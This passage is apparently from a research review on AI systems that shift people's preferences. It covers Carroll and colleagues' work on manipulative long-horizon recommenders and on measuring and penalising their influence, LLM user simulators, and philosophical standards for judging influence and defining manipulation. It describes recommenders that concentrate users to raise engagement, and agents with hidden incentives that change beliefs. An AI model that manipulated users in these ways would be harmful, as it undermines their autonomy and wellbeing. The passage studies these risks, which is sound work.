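where x_t is the item the user picks under π. The first term is the item's value to the person the policy has produced. The second is the value of the same item to the person they would have been under the trusted shifts. A large D therefore means that users enjoy what they pick mainly because their preferences have departed from the trusted path.

D is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Suppose preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between the two. A policy has left a user at 0 degrees who would otherwise be at 90:

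| Item the user picks | Value under the policy's preferences | Value under the trusted preferences | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| at 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| at 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| at 90° | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The user's preferences are 90 degrees from the trusted ones in every row. D can still be zero because it measures how the change affects the value of the chosen items, not its size. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel across steps and users. A D of zero is therefore not evidence that a policy has no influence in the sense of Definition 6.

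The same formula determines what happens when developers use D as a penalty during training. If they subtract ν₁ times the distance from initial preferences and ν₂ times the distance from natural ones, the objective at each step becomes

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × value now + ν₁ × value under initial preferences + ν₂ × value under natural preferences.

Carroll and colleagues weight the three terms equally, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third. The penalty therefore rewards items that three versions of the user would value on average, so a policy can still change users' preferences a lot if the items score well with all three.

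### Recommenders for simulated users

Nobody can observe real users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences they had set. Preferences and items were directions on a circle, and most users started near 130 degrees. At each step, users tended to move towards preferences that they expected to be easier to satisfy. If the latest slate of recommendations had many items of one kind, they expected even more of that kind in future, so their preferences tended to shift towards it.

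The researchers also made users' choices less random around two points, 80 degrees (β = 1) and 270 degrees (β = 4). A recommender gets more engagement from people who reliably pick what they value, so it gains by moving users to 270 degrees. Under random slates, most users drifted towards 80 degrees instead.

The records for training the networks came from 10,000 simulated histories of 10 steps each, with a quarter of them held back for checking. Carroll and colleagues then trained *myopic* recommenders, which maximise the reward from the next step only, and long-horizon ones, which maximise the total. To test the distance separately from the networks, they first trained and scored these recommenders with full access to the simulated users and the way their preferences changed:

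| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement of the four. It achieved this by concentrating users in one region, far from where they started. On balance, they would have disliked the items they picked if their preferences had developed naturally. Its distance from the natural shifts was 7.49 + 1.09 = 8.58, compared with 3.70 for the myopic recommender. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction but less far, so a short horizon reduced the influence without removing it.

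The penalty kept users of the long-horizon recommender closer to both their initial and their natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30 percent drop that few companies would consider slight. The penalised policy also shows that D can be negative in practice. Its distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, which means that users would have valued the items more under their initial preferences than they actually did.

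The high sum of 16.05 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise that sum, so a high value confirms that the training succeeded. The sum measures something users should care about only if the two trusted shifts are in fact trustworthy.

### When the preferences are estimates

A real platform would have to calculate these scores from the networks' estimates. The networks predicted preferences one step ahead almost as well as an ideal method that knew how preferences change. They also reproduced the drift under random slates, but this was a mild test because in half of the recorded histories the recommender had shown the random slate about 80 percent of the time.

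The estimates were much less accurate for the long-horizon recommenders. Carroll and colleagues trained two of these on the true simulated users and two on the learned model of them. In the table below, the distances are engagement minus value under natural preferences, calculated from the paper's scores:

| Long-horizon recommender | Value under natural preferences: true / estimated | Distance from natural shifts: true / estimated | Sum: true / estimated |
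|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on true users | −1.09 / 2.05 | 8.58 / 3.53 | 6.33 / 8.91 |
| Penalised, trained on true users | 4.57 / 3.88 | 0.71 / 1.54 | 16.05 / 14.87 |
| Unpenalised, trained on learned model | −1.83 / 1.48 | 8.23 / 5.01 | 3.36 / 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained on learned model | 4.43 / 4.41 | 1.05 / 1.37 | 15.52 / 15.15 |

In the most important comparison, both penalised recommenders scored higher than both unpenalised ones, on the true sums and on the estimated ones. The two penalised recommenders swapped places, but the gap between them was small. Training the penalised recommender on the learned model lowered its true sum only slightly, from 16.05 to 15.52. In this environment, developers could have trained a less manipulative recommender without experimenting on anyone.

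The model estimated the size of the influence less accurately. For both unpenalised recommenders, the estimated value under natural preferences was positive, but the true value was negative. The model also understated their distance from the natural shifts by 59 and 39 percent, so it underestimated influence most for the policies that influenced users most. A company that rejected every policy with an estimated distance above 4 would have approved the one whose true distance was 8.58. One likely reason for these errors is that such policies lead users into situations that the records rarely cover. The network for counterfactual preferences also performed somewhat worse than the others in separate tests.

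Carroll and colleagues say they designed the environment so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. The results show that the method can detect such behaviour, but not how often real recommenders behave this way. Real people's preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which the simulated users lacked, and learning how those preferences change might require far more varied data.

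Errors in the choice rule are harder to detect. The method still did well when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong β, but it got worse as they increased the error. Poor predictions of held-out choices are a warning sign, but good predictions are less informative because different preferences can lead to the same choices.

### A forecast for real listeners

A model of users can successfully forecast real users' behaviour under a new policy, at least over a short period. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, studied the screen where new YouTube Music users pick artists they like. They trained a model of users on records from an older policy for choosing which artists to show, simulated 200,000 users under a new policy, and compared the forecast with the behaviour of 500,000 real users after launch.

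The simulation predicted 1.36 percent more selections, and the real change was 1.17 percent. It also predicted that users would see 1.02 percent fewer artists, and they saw 0.78 percent fewer. The evidence for the drop in artists is stronger, because the 95 percent intervals for both the predicted and real changes in selections include zero. An earlier live experiment with about 134,000 people was less useful because its interval for selections was wide, from −5.05 to +3.04 percent. But the simulation's narrower interval reflects only chance variation among simulated users. Simulating more users would narrow it further without correcting errors in the model.

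Hsu and colleagues expect such forecasts to work when the records cover varied behaviour and the new policy is not radically different from earlier ones. These conditions are least likely to hold for the policies that matter most here, such as a long-horizon recommender that has learned a new way to change its users. The study also covered only one session and kept each simulated user's musical taste fixed, so it supports forecasts of what people will click but does not show whether anyone can forecast how their preferences will change.

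Hsu and colleagues estimated new users' tastes from the artists that earlier users had listened to most in the weeks after signing up, rather than from sign-up choices alone. A platform could likewise check predicted preferences against data other than the clicks that trained the model, such as surveys.

### Language models in place of people

Click records are little help with chatbots, whose users reply in their own words. Researchers increasingly use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to simulate those users. Recommender research also uses this method. For instance, *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) compares two kinds of recommender using simulated users that have a persona and a memory. Researchers don't have to write down a choice rule for these users and can ask them what they believe. But the rule then comes from the language model,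 and researchers can only tell whether it is a good one by comparing the simulated users with real people.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, made this comparison person by person. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six language models then simulated each participant. When the models were given a participant's real initial view, five of the six showed no significant bias towards either side on average. Their individual predictions were still off by 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. When the models had to infer the initial view from demographics and personality, all six failed to reproduce the final views.

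The models' stated opinions also changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts. A simulation with this error can match the average shift but get the distribution wrong. Suppose everyone starts out neutral, and a chatbot moves 10 percent of real people by two points but 20 percent of simulated people by one. The mean shift and the Wasserstein distance are 0.2 in both cases, but total variation is 0.10 for the real people and 0.20 for the simulated ones.

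Small errors can also build up over a long simulation, because each step starts from the views the previous step produced. Pohl and colleagues call this risk *simulation drift*. The language models in their study leaned towards neutral answers. If each step wrongly removed a tenth of everyone's distance from neutral, only 35 percent of any difference between two policies would remain after ten steps, and a real difference of 20 points would look like 7. Comparing a policy with a baseline doesn't cancel this error, because the drift shrinks the difference between them.

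Carroll and colleagues could at least rely on their model to rank policies, but when language models stand in for users, even the ranking can depend on the simulator. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested six persuaders on three kinds of simulated people in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. One persuader only repeated that a claim was true or false. It ranked second when the listener was an ordinary language model, first when the language model also had a description of how the relevant beliefs connect, and last when the listener was a simulator that updates an explicit network of beliefs. In one debate about internet censorship, repetition moved the ordinary language model's rating from 0.03 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 0.03.

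Moore and colleagues assume that repetition persuades people poorly. They did not measure this, because the human participants in the study talked only with GPT-5. It is also unclear whether their belief network is the accurate simulator. A language model judged the network's conversations to be about as humanlike as real ones, but the network was barely better than the other two simulators at predicting final beliefs (an average error of 0.143 against 0.145). Still, at least one of the three rankings must be wrong about people. A developer who trained a chatbot against the wrong simulator could end up with one that exploits the simulator's quirks, and would learn little about the chatbot's effect on users.

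A simulator's errors may also depend on how a policy persuades people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared language models with people who had reported online whether a reply changed their view. The models gave less weight to emotional appeals than the people did, and more to signs of credibility. A simulation might therefore underestimate the influence of a warm companion chatbot and overestimate the influence of a chatbot that sounds like an expert.

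Another difference is that real people object and leave. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for its resemblance to people, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators were too cooperative, seldom pushed back when the AI made mistakes, and rated the conversations too favourably. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated user in the standard version of that test cannot decline the goal. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users also had to pick an item from every slate. A policy has more steps in which to influence a user who can't leave, and the people most annoyed by an attempt at influence are probably the first to leave.

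Carroll and colleagues want to predict the effect of replacing one policy with another, and the most direct test of such predictions comes from online shopping. *UserArena* (2026) compares eight simulators with a real experiment on two ways of ranking products. The simulators' estimates of the effect on clicks ranged from 0.004 to 2.154 times the recorded effect. The closest estimate was 0.713 times the recorded effect, and two general-purpose GPT-6 models overestimated it by 58 and 115 percent. This test covers one pair of policies and one measure of behaviour, so simulators may do better or worse in other comparisons. Preference change could well be harder to predict than clicks. According to *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), which places simulated users in a simulated daily life, such simulated contexts may miss abrupt shifts in preference.

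None of this refutes the 2022 method, whose networks learn from a platform's own users and don't depend on how a language model represents people. But those networks have not been tested in a comparable way, and the failures suggest what such a test should include. A platform could check its model's predictions against the results of past experiments whose data were kept out of training. It could add a deliberately weak policy to see whether the model overestimates its effect, and compare whole distributions of behaviour as well as averages, as *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) does for language models. If several models that pass these checks all rank a policy among the most influential, developers have a reason to drop it before anyone uses it. If the models' results conflict, researchers would learn more from a small trial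 that they can stop early than from further simulation.

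## Using the person's own evaluations as the standard

Trials and simulations can show how much a policy changes people, but not whether the change is bad for them. One natural answer is to let those people decide. The developer then avoids imposing a view of how others should live, and most people know far more about their own lives than a developer does. If a tutoring app has left a woman fascinated by algebra, she seems the right person to say whether that was a good thing.

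The system may have changed the person whose evaluations serve as the standard. Alice had asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Now that it has soothed her worries, she approves of what it did, though she would have been horrified before. Both judgements are sincere, so if the developer is told to respect her judgement, he still doesn't know which one to follow.

### When no policy is best for every self

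Carroll and colleagues define this problem formally. Suppose that one cognitive state, θ, evaluates everything that happens, including what happens while the person is in some other state. The value of a policy π is then

EU_θ(π) = E_π[Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})],

where the sum runs over the horizon. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher value. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach.

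Bob's situation is ambiguous because natural Bob and influenced Bob rank different policies highest. Over three steps, natural Bob gives 30 points to always doing nothing and fewer to any policy that shows him conspiracy content. Influenced Bob gives 300 points to always showing the content and fewer to any policy that ever withholds it.

Selves can disagree without creating ambiguity in this sense. One might love a piece of music and another only tolerate it, but if both rank the same policy first, the AI can follow that policy despite their disagreement.

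When a situation is ambiguous, someone has to choose whose evaluation counts. The table shows what four choices imply for Bob if he starts out natural. In each cell, the first number is the score for always showing the content, and the second is the score for always doing nothing.

| Who judges | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The self of each moment | −100 / 10 | 0 / 20 | 100 / 30 |
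| The final self | 100 / 10 | 200 / 20 | 300 / 30 |
| The initial self | −100 / 10 | −200 / 20 | −300 / 30 |
| Influenced Bob, whatever happens | 100 / −100 | 200 / −200 | 300 / −300 |

### The self of each moment

*Real-time reward* counts each step for as much as the person values it at the time. The argument for this is that nobody else lives through that moment, so nobody is better placed to rate it.

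Over three steps, showing Bob the content scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone scores 30. His objection counts only for the one step at which he still holds it, and his enthusiasm over the next two outweighs it. Over two steps, showing him the content scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. So by this standard, whether the system should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist depends on how long it expects to deal with him.

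This result may mean that Bob is better off as a contented conspiracy theorist, but only if the numbers measure how well his life is going. Carroll and colleagues argue that summing them makes sense only if values add up over time and both Bobs use the same scale. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions, and the second can change the result here. Suppose one point on influenced Bob's scale is worth k points on natural Bob's. Over three steps, showing the content then scores −100 + 200k, which is more than 30 only if k is above 0.65, and we can't work out k from Bob's ratings.

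If natural Bob sets his rating to block the influence, influenced Bob can set his to secure it. This is a problem for the objection that natural Bob would have rated the first step far below −100 if he truly dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist. For example, natural Bob could report −300, which lowers the three-step total to −100. Influenced Bob could then report 200 instead of 100 for each of the other two steps, which brings the total back to 100, and neither has any reason to stop exaggerating.

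Maximizing real-time reward can lead an AI to influence a person even when their original and influenced selves would both rather it always did nothing. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person again has two cognitive states, and the AI can influence them or do nothing. In the original state, the person gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to influence. In the influenced state, they give 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Over three steps, always doing nothing scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing the person twice and then doing nothing scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Influence raises the total because the influenced self rates both actions higher.

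A hedonist who defended the 45 points on the grounds that the person is more satisfied would be using a theory of what is good for people to overrule what this person wants in either state.

### The final self

*Final reward* evaluates every step by the preferences the person has at the end. People often understand an experience better after it, and many are later grateful for things they resisted, such as piano lessons or a move abroad. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives a reason to think that hindsight is sometimes indispensable. Some experiences change both what people know and what they care about, so nobody can work out beforehand how much they would value them. Her examples include having a child and becoming a vampire.

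But the vampire example also shows why hindsight is a poor guide. In Paul's story, friends who have already become vampires enthusiastically recommend the change. They know what being a vampire is like, but the change has also given them a vampire's preferences, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that someone with human preferences should join them.

Even over a single step, influencing Bob scores 100 and not influencing him scores 10, because the AI's action also determines which Bob does the judging. This standard ignores natural Bob's −100, which real-time reward counts for one step. Carroll and colleagues describe the objective as giving an AI "carte blanche" to influence people. A company could meet this standard by making a bad product and changing its customers until they liked it.

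A similar standard has defenders in the debate about *nudges*, which are small changes institutions make to how they present choices in order to steer people. Carroll and colleagues report that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected in 2022 that this test can mislead when the nudge has manipulated people's preferences. He proposed that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it.

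### The initial self

*Initial reward* uses the preferences the person had at the start. The system had no chance to influence those preferences, which is a major advantage. If Bob starts out natural, the AI leaves him alone, regardless of the horizon.

People sometimes ask others to side with their present self against a later one. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it if he ever asks her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit suggests that she may reasonably feel bound by her promise, since she made it to the young man and the older one cannot release her. Alice's request that her assistant refuse her future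 orders for fast food puts the assistant in the wife's position.

The same feature causes the standard's main failure. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first meets him, his initial self gives 300 points to always showing the content and −300 to doing nothing. The AI will keep him as he is, even though he would have returned to his natural state on his own at the next step. If he did return to it, the AI would ignore his objections and turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Asking Bob again every month does not fix this reward lock-in, because a locked-in Bob will say that he wants to stay that way.

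Lock-in can also prevent someone from discovering a new taste. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a robot and a person make soup together. At first, the person enjoys only delivering finished plates. Doing a job makes the person like it more, so putting one onion in a pot would shift their taste halfway towards onions. The robot optimises for the person's original preferences, which place no value on handling onions, so it has a reason to block the person from adding the first onion, even when that onion would help them score points.

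Relying on the initial self doesn't always preserve that self either, because someone may want a life that would change them. Derek, another of Carroll and colleagues' characters, longs to be a poet but would hate being one. Serving his initial preference makes him miserable, and the standard doesn't limit how miserable he may become.

### One self above the others

A developer could instead choose one cognitive state and use it to evaluate everything, whether or not the person is ever in that state. Carroll and colleagues call this *privileged reward*. It suits anyone who thinks one version of the person is right. If that version is natural Bob, the AI never shows him conspiracy content, even if he starts out influenced. This avoids the lock-in that initial reward would cause.

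The best-known proposals rely on the evaluations of an idealized self that no real person matches. Ideal observer theory, which Roderick Firth set out in 1952, uses the judgments of a fully informed and impartial observer as its standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) would have AI act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were closer to the people they hope to be. These proposals are appealing because a fully informed Bob would know that the conspiracy theories are false, and a fully informed Alice would know what her diet is doing to her.

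A developer can't ask such a self, though, and has to guess the answers. Kanwal and Tran face the same difficulty. Their framework aims at the person's true well-being over a whole interaction, which includes flourishing as well as satisfied preferences, and they accept that a system could only estimate it imperfectly.

Describing the ideal also requires a judgment about which preferences deserve respect. Franklin and colleagues point out that choosing the usual conditions, such as careful reflection and plenty of time, already means taking a view on this. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional. The calm observer is the wrong judge for a man who trusts what he feels when he is in love more than what he concludes at his desk. So the developer can't simply find out who the ideal Bob is, because the answer depends partly on Bob's own views about how to think.

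A compromise is to give every self some weight. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that people facing a decision that will change them should use a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. If influenced Bob has weight w and natural Bob has weight 1 − w, each step scores

- 200w − 100 when the AI shows the content, and
- 10 − 110w when it does nothing.

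Showing the content scores higher than doing nothing whenever w is above about 0.35. With equal weights, showing it scores 0 and doing nothing scores −45, so treating the two Bobs equally would make him a conspiracy theorist. The result depends on the weights, which someone still has to choose. Pettigrew's proposal concerns people deciding about their own lives, where each person can set the weights. An AI dealing with Bob would need to take them from one of the two Bobs. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that weights and values can be cleanly separated, since natural Bob's −100 may already reflect how little he cares about pleasing a future conspiracy theorist.

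### Acting only when every self agrees

Another approach avoids choosing a judge by giving each of them a veto. Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every reachable self rates it at least as high as the no-op policy:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

Several policies may pass this test, and some may be needlessly weak. *ParetoUD* refines the test by keeping only the Pareto efficient ones. It excludes a passing policy if another passing policy is at least as good for every self and better for at least one.

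This standard permits influence as long as none of the person's selves objects, so it could allow a tutor or a therapy chatbot to do its job. It also doesn't require the selves' ratings to share a common scale. Multiplying all of influenced Bob's ratings by ten would change the real-time sum but not whether he prefers one policy to another.

For Bob, only inaction passes. If a policy shows him the content at n of H steps on average, natural Bob rates the policy at 10(H − n) − 100n = 10H − 110n and inaction at 10H, so any policy with n above zero fails. Influenced Bob's approval is not enough for a policy to pass, even though he would welcome the content and rates inaction as low as possible.

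Inaction always passes because the test compares it with itself. EU_θ(π_noop) is never lower than EU_θ(π_noop), however much the person changes in the meantime. Kanwal and Tran write that inaction always passes because it "leaves reward unchanged by construction", but people change under the no-op policy too. If Bob starts out influenced, doing nothing returns him to his natural state, and inaction still passes.

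The Pareto refinement can also rule out inaction. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI can persuade Taylor to pursue either career, or it can do nothing. Whichever career Taylor takes up, the resulting self likes that career best, so the situation is normatively ambiguous. But every self, including the stuck one, thinks that staying stuck is the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore rejects inaction and allows the AI to encourage either career. It provides no basis for choosing between them, and leaving a person's career to an arbitrary choice by software is hardly satisfactory. Carroll and colleagues suggest that voting rules from social choice theory might divide the gains fairly among the selves.

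Because the test compares every policy with inaction, the choice of baseline can reverse the result. Suppose the developer's baseline is a previous version of the system that always showed Bob the content. Influenced Bob gave that version the highest possible rating, so he vetoes any policy that ever withholds the content, and the only policy that passes is to keep showing it.

### A case where influence passes

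In their Dehydration example, Carroll and colleagues describe a man who drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can do nothing, or it can make him more anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three or four units. His ratings combine his disappointment at missing his target with the discomfort of his anxiety.

If the AI persuades him to aim for three, he drinks two. Each possible self can compare this with the one unit he would otherwise drink:

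| The self who judges | With one unit | With two units |
|---|---|---|
| Aims for two | misses by one | reaches the target |
| Aims for three | misses by two | misses by one |
| Aims for four | misses by three | misses by two |

The anxiety cost seems to depend only on which self is judging. If so, it is the same in both columns and does not affect the comparison, and every self then prefers two units to one. Carroll and colleagues list persuading him to aim for three as a policy that satisfies ParetoUD. This policy clearly influences him, since he would keep aiming for two without the AI.

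But he feels worse after the persuasion. He rates his day at −1 before the AI intervenes, and at −5 once he aims for three units and drinks two, because he is anxious and still falls short. If the first of three days passes before the persuasion takes effect, his ratings at the time would total −1 − 5 − 5 = −11, compared with −3 if the AI had left him alone. His original self, who cares only about reaching two units, prefers the persuasion because he rates the three days at −1 in total with it and −3 without it.

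So a policy can win the approval of every self and still make the person less satisfied each day. Carroll and colleagues write that the criterion guarantees "no harm to any 'self'", but this holds only for harm as measured by each self's reward function. The selves evaluate how much water he drinks but not whether he should become more anxious, because a DR-MDP's reward functions do not directly evaluate changes from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues mark this policy as hard to assess.

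The test can also be far too strict. Suppose a language tutor could teach a woman Spanish, and she would be glad of it for the rest of her life. The same tutor could, if it tried, talk her into despising foreign languages. If it did, she would rate the lessons below inaction, so the lessons fail the test even though nobody intends to change her in that way. A system with more power over people could change their evaluations in more ways, and any one of those changes might make an action fail.

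Pettigrew's condition of approval before and after counts only the evaluations of selves who actually come to exist. It would allow the Spanish lessons, but it would also allow keeping Bob a conspiracy theorist if he started out as one. He would like the content before and after, and natural Bob would never exist to object. Giving a veto to selves who never come to exist makes the test impractical, but in Bob's case it also protects him from lock-in.

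### Preferences about preferences

The man in the Dehydration example might have had an opinion about becoming anxious if anyone had asked. Franklin and colleagues call such opinions *meta-preferences*, meaning preferences about which preferences to have. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. Franklin and colleagues distinguish these from *preference-change preferences*, which concern how a preference comes about. A woman could be happy to develop a taste for opera by listening to it but not by hypnosis.

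Meta-preferences seem to provide what the earlier standards lacked. If natural Bob does not want to become a conspiracy theorist, his preference is a direct reason not to make him one, and nobody has to infer that reason from his ratings of individual videos. If Alice wishes she enjoyed vegetables, an assistant that helps her learn to enjoy them serves a preference she already has. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that reward functions can evaluate changes from one cognitive state to another.

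Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a man who loves football but vaguely thinks he ought to like poetry has not authorised an app to change his tastes.

A system can also change meta-preferences. Influenced Bob probably wants more than conspiracy videos. He may be proud of seeing through official accounts and dread becoming naive again. If so, each Bob has a meta-preference for staying as he is, and the developer again has to choose between them.

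According to Carroll and colleagues, the economist David George argued in 2001 that this regress need not defeat the approach. Most changes affect ordinary preferences, and people can still judge those changes as long as their second-order preferences do not change along with them. An advertisement may make the smoker want more cigarettes while he still wishes he wanted none. This argument works well for cravings but seems less reassuring for chatbots, which can discuss with users what sort of person to be and so might change their second-order preferences too.

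Researchers could run a trial to test whether a given system changes people's meta-preferences. They could ask participants at the start and end how they would like to change, both in the group that used the system and in a comparison group. If the system shifted the answers, the later ones would not be independent evidence that its influence was acceptable. The developer could use the earlier answers instead, but relying on them could lock people into their first idea of who they wanted to become.

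Kanwal and Tran use "meta-preferences" differently, to mean limits that designers place on a system's policy rather than attitudes they find in its users. Two of their five meta-preferences rely on users' own evaluations, and a system could satisfy either in the wrong way.

Their condition of *reflective endorsement* requires that people's dissatisfaction with what happened stays below some limit when they look back from their final preferences. Suppose a developer measures Bob's dissatisfaction as the gap between the best rating that his final self could have given and the rating he does give. Over three steps:

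| Policy | Final Bob | His rating | His best possible rating | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | natural | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always show the content | influenced | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Show it once, then do nothing | natural | −80 | 30 | 110 |

Leaving Bob alone passes the test, and so does converting him completely. He has regrets only under the policy that influences him and then lets him recover. Kanwal and Tran mention that a developer could require endorsement over a period of time rather than at a single point, which would help if the influence wore off within that period. They also have a condition against making people's factual beliefs less accurate. That condition would cover Bob's case, but it depends on the accuracy of his beliefs rather than his approval.

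Their condition of *inner coherence* limits the conflict between a person's layers of preference, such as a craving for crisps and a commitment to staying healthy. A system could reduce the measured conflict either by helping Alice eat in a way that fits her commitment or by weakening the commitment until it no longer bothers her. Kanwal and Tran clearly have the first in mind, since in their example a person revises an instrumental goal so that it again supports a deeper commitment, but their formula gives the deeper layer no priority.

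### Bob and Diana again

All these standards are based on numbers that represent how each self evaluates what happens. Carroll and colleagues use the case of Diana and her AI trainer to argue that such numbers cannot be enough. The model of her case is the same as Bob's except for the labels. A nudge replaces the conspiracy video, and only Diana's energised self wants the nudge.

Any rule that uses only the states, actions, transitions and rewards must therefore treat the two cases alike. Under initial reward, the AI leaves both Bob and Diana alone. Under final reward, it influences both, as it does under real-time reward over three or more steps. ParetoUD permits only inaction in both cases. If the right thing is to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, as many people would say, then every such rule gets at least one case wrong.

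The argument shows that if the right answers for the two people differ, something outside the model must explain why. It does not prove that there is no right answer for either person. It also depends on the two judgements. Anyone who thinks a tired woman is entitled to stay on her couch can consistently leave both people alone, and Carroll and colleagues take this view seriously. They grant the contrary judgement only for the sake of argument, and in their table they mark leaving Diana alone as more or less acceptable.

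The obvious reply is that the model leaves out relevant facts. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, while energised Diana need not be mistaken about anything. She may also have installed the trainer herself because she knew she would not feel like exercising, whereas Bob made no such request. If the model recorded the accuracy of beliefs, or meta-preferences, it would distinguish the two cases, and a rule could then treat them differently.

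Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete model, but doubt that anyone could complete it in practice. A developer can easily write one rule for Bob and another for Diana. But a social media platform may influence its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once, and nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter to each. Reward learning could also plausibly return the same numbers for two situations that people would judge in opposite ways.

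The reply seems right in principle, and researchers can often find out the two facts it appeals to. But using them means giving up the idea that the person's evaluations are the whole standard, because someone has to decide that a false belief discredits the preferences built on it, or that installing the trainer in the morning counts as consent to its nagging in the evening. Influenced Bob, who believes the theories are true, would say his preferences don't rest on a false belief, and tired Diana might say she has changed her mind.

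## Judging how the influence works and whether training rewards it

The difference between Bob and Diana seems to be how the AI changes them. On one widely held view, whether influence is acceptable depends on how it works much more than on how large a change it causes. On this view, a chatbot may change someone's mind completely by giving good reasons, but it may not trick them even slightly.

Suppose 20 percent of travellers would book a certain hotel without a chatbot. One chatbot truthfully tells them about a recent renovation, and 60 percent book. Another falsely claims that only two rooms are left, and 21 percent book. Total variation is 0.40 for the honest chatbot and 0.01 for the dishonest one, so a limit on the amount of influence would block the honest chatbot and allow the dishonest one.

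Judging the means of influence requires information that the two distributions don't contain. In their work on online manipulation, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares this definition with others and finds that they depend on four questions: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether the influence does harm.

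### Influence that people don't notice

Carroll et al. (2023) define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change them. Covertness matters because people can't consent to influence they don't notice, and they may fail to resist it. To measure it, a researcher has to find out what users know about the system. Asking them directly is unreliable, because the question may prompt them to say yes, and because even the developers may not understand how the system works.

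Whether influence counts as covert depends on what users would have to know. If they would have to understand how the system works, almost all of a recommender's influence is covert, because hardly anyone understands how it ranks posts. The same goes for a program that picks the order of maths exercises so that pupils learn faster. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation more narrowly, as covertly steering someone towards an objective that the system hides from them. The maths program isn't manipulative by this definition, because pupils know that it is meant to teach them maths. A chatbot that recommends a hotel because it earns a secret commission is manipulative, even if everything it tells travellers about the hotel is true. The paper also cites a finding by Shen and colleagues that AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs, at least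 in the short term, during everyday conversations about advice.

The 2023 paper suggests that manipulation probably has to be covert, because people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. But the paper also describes coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and some influence that people know about is neither persuasion nor coercion in that sense. Suppose a man's language app counts the days he has practised in a row. He knows that the counter works on his fear of losing his streak, and he resents it, but he still opens the app every night. He hasn't agreed to the tactic, and he isn't being coerced, because he could stop whenever he liked. I would still call the counter manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

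### Deception, weaknesses and reasoning

Under most definitions, a deceiver intends someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. To apply this, a researcher needs to know the facts, what the listener believes and, if the deceiver is an AI, what could count as its belief and intention. True statements can mislead, so checking each sentence for accuracy is not enough. In an example from the 2023 paper, someone who wants to keep a traveller off a plane tells them about recent crashes, all of them real. A better check would compare the traveller's estimate of the danger with the real danger, before and after the conversation.

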